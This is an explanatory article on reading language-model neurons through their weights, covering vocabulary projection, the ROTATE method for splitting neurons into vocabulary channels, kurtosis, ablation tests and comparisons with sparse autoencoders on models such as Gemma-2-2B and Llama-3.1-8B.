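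The projection makes most sense in layers where the internal vectors resemble word vectors. In early layers they are close to the vectors the model uses for its input tokens, and in late layers they are close to those it uses to predict the next token. Some models, including Google's Gemma-2-2B, use the same matrix for both purposes, so one projection is reasonable in both early and late layers. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B has separate matrices, so projecting its early layers through the output matrix is hard to justify.

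A neuron in a language model also has *output weights*, which determine what it adds to the vector when it is active. Projecting these gives the tokens that the neuron makes more or less likely. A label for what the neuron responds to should come from the input weights, but much of the research has used projections of the output weights instead.

### From output weights to input weights

To study the input side, Geva's team had graduate students read the 25 text fragments that most activated each of 160 neurons. The students found an average of 3.6 patterns per neuron. The team then projected each neuron's output weights and checked whether the top token matched the actual next token in the text that activated the neuron most. The tokens almost never matched in layers 1 to 10, but the share of matches rose quickly from layer 11, reaching 3.5%.

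A random token would match only 0.0004% of the time, so the late layers do contain some vocabulary structure. For one neuron, the top token was *part*, and 92% of its top 50 fragments continued with that word, as in "owing in large part". But the test is strict, and more than 96% of neurons failed it even in the best layers.

Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, extended the projection to input weights. If E is the matrix of token vectors and E′ is a matrix that undoes it, so that EE′ is the identity matrix, then

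x · w = (xE) · (wE′ᵀ)

The left side is the neuron's usual weighted sum for an internal vector x. The right side multiplies the score for each token in x by that token's weight and adds up the products, as a bag-of-words neuron does.

The resemblance has limits. In a bag of words, nearly all inputs are zero, but an internal vector has a nonzero score for almost every one of GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens, so a list of ten words leaves out many more of the inputs that contribute to the sum. The word weights also aren't unique. There are many more tokens than numbers in the vector, so many different matrices E′ satisfy the equation, and each gives different word weights with the same sums. The same problem arose with *hong* and *kong*, but here it affects the whole vocabulary.

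In practice, Dar and colleagues replace E′ with the transpose of E, which is not an exact inverse, because they found that the top tokens from the standard exact inverse represent the whole vector poorly. They also leave out biases and the rescaling step. One check supported their method. After they trained GPT-2 further to classify film reviews, projecting the *changes* in its weights produced words that express opinions about films.

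#### Combining the projection with texts

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* compared projections with activating texts on the same neurons. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) gave a language model the 50 highest and 50 lowest tokens from each neuron's output projection and asked it to describe the neuron. A second model wrote five sentences that should activate the neuron and five that shouldn't. The description passed if the neuron's average activation was higher on the first five.

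For 2,560 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, descriptions passed 71.2% of the time when they came from the projection, 85.6% when they came from activating texts, and 86.7% when they came from both. An unrelated description should pass about half the time, because one of the two averages has to be higher. So the projection carries information about what activates a neuron, but less than the texts do, and it adds little to them on this test.

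It was more useful for predicting a neuron's effect on the model's output. In one example, a neuron activates on sentences about business competition and promotes words about war. Together, the two descriptions suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither would suggest alone.

In a smaller comparison using 64 sparse-autoencoder features from Llama-3.1-8B, descriptions from the output weights passed the activation test 27% of the time, while those from the input weights passed only 14% of the time. The margins of error overlap, so this is weak evidence, but it is discouraging for reading input weights, which one might have expected to do much better.

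### Splitting a neuron into vocabulary channels

The projected list of a polysemantic neuron will mix the neuron's topics or hide them. In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) try to separate the topics using the weights alone. Their method, ROTATE, searches near the neuron's weight vector for directions that give a few tokens very high or very low scores.

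They measure this with the kurtosis of the scores:

Kurt(z) = average of [(zᵢ − μ)/σ]⁴ − 3

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores. Subtracting 3 gives a bell curve a kurtosis of 0. Suppose 990 of 1,000 tokens have scores that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the other ten have scores of 10 or −10, five of each. Those ten tokens raise the kurtosis from about 0 to about 23.

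#### Does high kurtosis mean one concept?

Avrahamy and colleagues tested kurtosis on *concept vectors*, neurons that Hong and others had identified as promoting one concept. The median concept vector had higher kurtosis than 90% of random neurons from the same layers in Llama-2-7B, and 95% in OLMo-7B. In a related model, OLMo-2-7B, kurtosis was near zero before training and rose sharply early in training, so high kurtosis isn't a by-product of the architecture.

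The first comparison is partly circular, because the concept vectors already had word lists with a single theme. Kurtosis also depends only on the scores, not on what the tokens mean. If five religious words and five computing words had the extreme scores, the kurtosis would be the same as for ten religious words. Under-trained tokens with unusually long vectors can also raise kurtosis, and the researchers had to exclude known cases because the search kept finding them.

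Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) later used kurtosis on a larger scale in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*. They looked for neurons whose activations match those of a neuron in a separately trained model. In the Pythia family, the average kurtosis of these neurons' output projections rises with model size, while the average for all other neurons stays near zero. Matching neurons also make up a smaller share of the total in larger models. If kurtosis is a fair guide, most neurons in a large model won't have a clear list of top tokens. Dravid's team treats kurtosis only as proxy evidence for monosemantic neurons.

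*DV-Lens* (2026) compares directions derived from model parameters with matched random directions. In the eight models it highlights, the kurtosis of the parameter directions was 2.55 higher on average, but some of the resulting token lists consisted mostly of fragments. High kurtosis means that a few tokens stand out, and a person still has to check whether they belong together.

#### The search

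ROTATE starts with a neuron's weight vector w and looks for a rotated version v that minimises

L = −λ log(1 + Kurt(vU)) + 1 − cos(w, v)

The first part rewards high kurtosis. The second penalises moving away from the neuron, because otherwise the search could end at any direction with a striking word list. The number λ sets the balance between the two.

Suppose a neuron's weights are an equal mixture of two perpendicular directions, one for religion and one for computing. Rotating the weights by 45 degrees to the pure religion direction reduces their cosine with the original weights from 1 to 0.71, a drop of 0.29. With λ at 0.3, the rotation improves the objective only if it makes 1 + Kurt at least 2.7 times as large.

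Technically, the search uses a reflection instead of a rotation:

R = I − 2hhᵀ/‖h‖²

The method learns only the vector h and then computes v as wR. Combining two reflections into a true rotation gave practically the same results.

Avrahamy and colleagues call each direction they find a *vocabulary channel*. Running the search again from a new random start tends to find the same channel, so they first *mask* the tokens responsible for it. They ignore every token whose score is more than a set number of standard deviations from the mean, then search again. They repeat this 50 times per weight vector. The complete procedure is:

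1. Choose a random h and compute v.
2. Adjust h until the loss L stops falling.
3. Record v as a channel.
4. Mask its extreme tokens and start again.

Four runs from different starting points found largely the same channels, with an average cosine similarity of 0.9 between matched pairs. Together, the 50 channels closely reconstruct the original weights, w. This is partly expected, because the loss keeps every channel near w, and w alone would reconstruct itself perfectly.

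The method finds the channels without using any text, but it is much slower than plain projection, which takes one matrix multiplication. Processing one layer of Gemma-2-2B, which has 9,216 neurons, takes about 3.8 hours on an H100, a high-end graphics processor.

### Neuron 9005

The paper works through neuron 9005 in layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B-it, the instruction-trained version of the model. Neurons in this model have two sets of input weights, and multiply the results:

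activation = f(w_gate · x) × (w_in · x)

The first factor, from the *gate* weights, is mostly positive and controls how strongly the neuron responds. The second factor determines whether the response is positive or negative.

Neuron 9005 has large positive activations on technical text about negation and signs, such as C code with comparison operators. Its large negative activations are on phrases about delay, such as "it wasn't until 1817".

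| | Negation and signs | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Gate channel | *negative, Negative* | *until, Until* |
| First factor | 2.16 | 4.41 |
| Channel in the second set of weights | *negative, positive* | *until, Until* |
| Second factor | 1.76 | −2.25 |
| Recorded activation | 2.76 | −4.53 |
| Tokens the neuron then promotes | *negative, positive*, dashes, closing brackets | *wasn't, didn't, until, hasta, wait* |

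The factors multiply to 3.80 and −9.92, which don't match the recorded activations. So the example explains why one activation is positive and the other negative, but not how large they are.

No single list could have described this neuron. It responds to both *until* and *negative*, but the two responses have opposite signs and promote different words. A reader who projected only the gate weights might find both words but would miss these differences. Glover's ranking by absolute value created a milder version of this problem by hiding the signs of the weights.

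The sign of a large response can matter in simpler neurons too. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* describes a neuron whose weighted sum reaches almost 4 on speech verbs such as *whispered* and *announced*, and about −7 on *is* and *are*. "Speech verbs" is still a fair label for that neuron, because its activation function, a smooth variant of ReLU, maps large negative sums to nearly zero. In neuron 9005, however, the negative response reaches the next layers and affects them.

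### Reading the top tokens directly

Avrahamy and colleagues also tested the plain method, in the closest thing in the literature to a direct trial of top-word reading in a language model. They projected a neuron's gate weights, took the top 50 tokens as one list, masked them, took the next 50, and so on. A language model then described each list the same way it described ROTATE's channels.

The descriptions were scored for *faithfulness* and *completeness*. For faithfulness, a language model wrote 40 sentences that fitted a description and 40 that didn't. The description passed if the fitting sentences activated the neuron significantly more than the others. For completeness, a language model was given a text that strongly activates the neuron and had to choose the matching description from five. The correct one described the neuron's channel that best matched the text, and the other four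 came from different neurons. Guessing would be right 20% of the time.

| Method | Faithfulness, Llama | Faithfulness, Gemma | Completeness, Llama | Completeness, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROTATE | 0.58–0.71 | 0.46–0.47 | 49–55% | 55–60% |
| Sparse-autoencoder features, described in the same way | 0.46–0.49 | 0.34–0.37 | 40% | 36–42% |
| Sparse-autoencoder features, existing descriptions | 0.41–0.45 | 0.33–0.35 | 41–44% | 42–49% |
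| FastICA | not tested | 0.25 | not tested | 18% |
| Plain lists of 50 tokens | not tested | 0.10 | not tested | 4% |
| Random baseline | 0.20–0.25 | 0.17–0.24 | 20% | 20% |

The plain lists did worse than the random baseline on both tests. The trial used only 20 neurons, ten from each of two layers. If we treat them as 20 independent yes-or-no results, a score of 0.10 is compatible with a true value of up to about 0.32, which is still well below ROTATE's score. A completeness of 4% is odd, because a judge with no information should get 20%. Perhaps the descriptions were so vague or strange that the judge preferred almost any alternative.

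This result counts against plain projection, but the top 50 tokens may still be useful. The score averages over all of a neuron's lists, including tokens 51 to 100 and those further down, which nobody would normally use to name a neuron. Gur-Arieh's descriptions, which used the top and bottom tokens of the *output* weights, did much better, but on an easier test. None of this applies directly to bag-of-words networks, which need no projection.

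#### Tokens from the middle of the ranking

The researchers tested whether ROTATE merely sorts a neuron's top tokens into groups. For 20 gate neurons, they looked up the rank of each channel's top 50 tokens in the neuron's raw projection. They found that 97.1% of these tokens were outside the raw top 200. The median rank was 122,302 out of 256,000.

Avrahamy and colleagues conclude that the channels reveal tokens that plain projection misses. This is possible because a channel can point in a quite different direction from the neuron's weights. If the cosine between them is 0.5, the part of the channel perpendicular to the weights is 0.87 times the channel's length. A token whose vector points along that part can score highly in the channel but near zero in the neuron.

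The median rank also means that the channels' tokens are hard to tell from random ones by raw score, since randomly chosen tokens would have a median rank of about 128,000. The search favors striking word lists, so some of the channels it finds could be products of the search rather than of the neuron. The faithfulness scores are the best evidence against this, because made-up channels shouldn't predict which sentences activate the neuron. But in Gemma, more than half of the channels failed that test.

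#### Against sparse autoencoders

ROTATE beat the sparse autoencoders in every layer of the main comparison. For each neuron, the researchers chose the 15 autoencoder features most closely aligned with its weights and treated them as that neuron's channels. They also described one set of features using the prompt they had used for ROTATE's channels, so better descriptions can't explain the whole difference.

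But the autoencoders were trained to describe the model's internal vectors in general, not to take apart a particular neuron. ROTATE also had up to 50 channels to match each text, compared with 15 features for the autoencoders, which may have helped it on completeness. The result shows that directions fitted to one neuron describe it better than directions taken from an autoencoder, which is not very surprising, but it doesn't show that ROTATE is better at the jobs sparse autoencoders were built to do.

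### Removing part of a neuron

*Ablation* means removing part of a network to see what changes. In a bag-of-words network, it can test a label directly. If "religion" is the right label for the invented five-word neuron, setting its weights for *scripture*, *christ* and *god* to zero should stop it from responding to religious documents. For the document with *christ*, *god* and *people*, this lowers the sum from 1.6 to −0.7, so a ReLU neuron outputs zero.

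ROTATE's channels allow the same kind of test in a language model. To remove a channel v, scaled to a length of 1, Avrahamy and colleagues compute

w′ = w − (w · v)v

For each neuron, researchers took the 1,000 texts that activated it most and assigned each text to the channel whose product with the text's internal vector was largest. Removing the assigned channel reduced the neuron's activation on that text almost to zero, while removing one of the neuron's other channels left it almost unchanged.

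Part of this contrast would appear even if every description of the channels were wrong. Removing v lowers the weighted sum by (w · v)(v · x), and the researchers chose v for each text because v · x was large. For example, suppose the sum is 3 and two channels both have w · v = 0.6. Removing the one with v · x = 5 lowers the sum to 0, while removing the one with v · x = 0.5 lowers it only to 2.7.

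The experiment shows that the neuron's response divides into parts that we can remove separately. To test the labels, we would have to sort the texts by label first. For example, a person could collect sentences about delay without seeing any of the model's numbers. If "delay" is the right label for the *until* channel, removing that channel should reduce the neuron's activation on those sentences and leave it unchanged on C code.

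To test output weights, the researchers inserted a neuron's weight vector into a prompt that leads the model to repeat whatever it is given, then counted the words the model produced. Removing a channel reduced the frequency of that channel's own top 50 tokens by 87% to 90%. Removing a different channel raised their frequency by 14% to 24% on average, though this varied widely between cases. In neuron 9005, the share of contractions such as *wasn't* and *didn't* fell from about 18% to 2%. This is stronger evidence than the arithmetic on the input side because the model itself turned the altered vector into words, but it still concerns what a neuron promotes rather than what it responds to.

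### Which description explains an activation better?

Users of these methods usually want one description of the whole neuron. To produce one, Avrahamy and colleagues asked a language model to combine the descriptions of 25 gate channels and channels from the second set of input weights. They wrote separate versions for positive and negative activations.

They then compared these with two kinds of description based on activating texts, for 150 neurons in three layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The first comes from MaxAct++, the strongest of the compared methods that use only activations, which writes several candidate descriptions and keeps the one that best predicts the neuron's activations. The second combines 20 top activating texts with the top tokens from plain projection. A language model saw a text that activates the neuron and chose which of two descriptions explained it better. It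 judged each pair twice, with the order swapped, and a description won only if the model chose it both times.

ROTATE did best on moderately strong activations. On texts ranked 100 to 500 by activation, it won 63% to 69% of comparisons with MaxAct++. It also beat the combined descriptions on those texts and on texts from a different collection. On the 100 top-ranked texts from the original collection, ROTATE and the combined descriptions were nearly tied.

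That pattern makes sense, since the texts that activate a neuron most strongly reveal little about its weaker responses, while its weights aren't biased toward either. Anyone studying what a neuron does on ordinary text therefore has a reason to look at its weights as well, even when activations are easy to record.

But the rules also helped ROTATE. The judge was told that a description should win if any one of its themes explained the text, and not to penalise it for the others, so a description assembled from dozens of channels can safely mention many themes. One winning description covered sleep, dreaming, bursting, hanging, central locations and code that filters arrays, and the text it explained was C++ code for looking up a host name. On a text about prose poems, MaxAct++ won with "references to poetic forms, styles, or innovation", while ROTATE's description listed code, numbers, syllables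 and coupons.

A label that names ten themes is hard to use and hard to prove wrong. A fairer comparison would also include texts that don't activate the neuron, because a poor label such as "written in English" can fit those texts as well as the ones that do. The faithfulness test does something similar for single channels, but nobody has reported such a test for the combined descriptions.

### How far the results reach

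The main experiments cover two models, with two layers per model and 100 neurons per layer. The researchers chose layers whose vectors fit the vocabulary well. In a wider check, every layer they tried scored above chance, but the chosen layers had the highest completeness. In Llama, completeness was 55% in layer 18 and 36% in layer 8. Results for an arbitrary layer will probably be closer to 36%.

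Language models wrote the descriptions and test sentences and judged the results. The researchers compared two of the judges with three graduate students on 50 cases per task, and both judges passed a statistical test for replacing a human annotator. This supports trusting the judges' choices between the options they saw, but it can't correct for rules that favour broad descriptions.

ROTATE is "data-free" in that it finds channels without any text, but the model that describes them receives up to five activating examples as well as the top 50 tokens. We therefore can't tell how good the descriptions would be from the weights alone. Running the test without the examples would show this, and would be more relevant to anyone who wants to label neurons without running the network.

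Dravid's team cites ROTATE, as do Oh, Ahn and Yu (2026) in *Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs*, but neither group repeats its experiments. The second paper's results do suggest how many neurons an *output* projection can describe. Oh and colleagues examined every neuron in three trained copies of a 405-million-parameter model. Only about one neuron in twelve noticeably changed the next-token scores, and most of those were in the last quarter of the layers. Most of the others mainly affected neurons in later layers, so the top tokens of their output weights reveal little about their role.

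Oh and colleagues also found that in about five of every six neurons, the output weights point away from the direction the neuron responds to. Neuron 6528 in Gemma, one of ROTATE's examples, fits this pattern. It has *ride* and *riding* at the top of channels in both sets of input weights, and its output weights suppress words about riding. A reader who saw only the tokens it promotes, such as *mother* and *parent*, would mislabel it. Gur-Arieh's descriptions may have avoided some of these mistakes because they also used the lowest-scoring tokens.

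Some neurons have functions that no list of words would describe. Avrahamy and colleagues mention neurons that regulate how confident a prediction is and others that respond to a token's position in the text. *DUNE* (2026) splits neurons without using the vocabulary. It collects texts that activate a neuron, groups them by how the inputs contribute to the activation, and divides the incoming weights into parts that add up exactly to the original neuron. This could separate functions unrelated to particular words, but it takes up to about two billion tokens of text per model.
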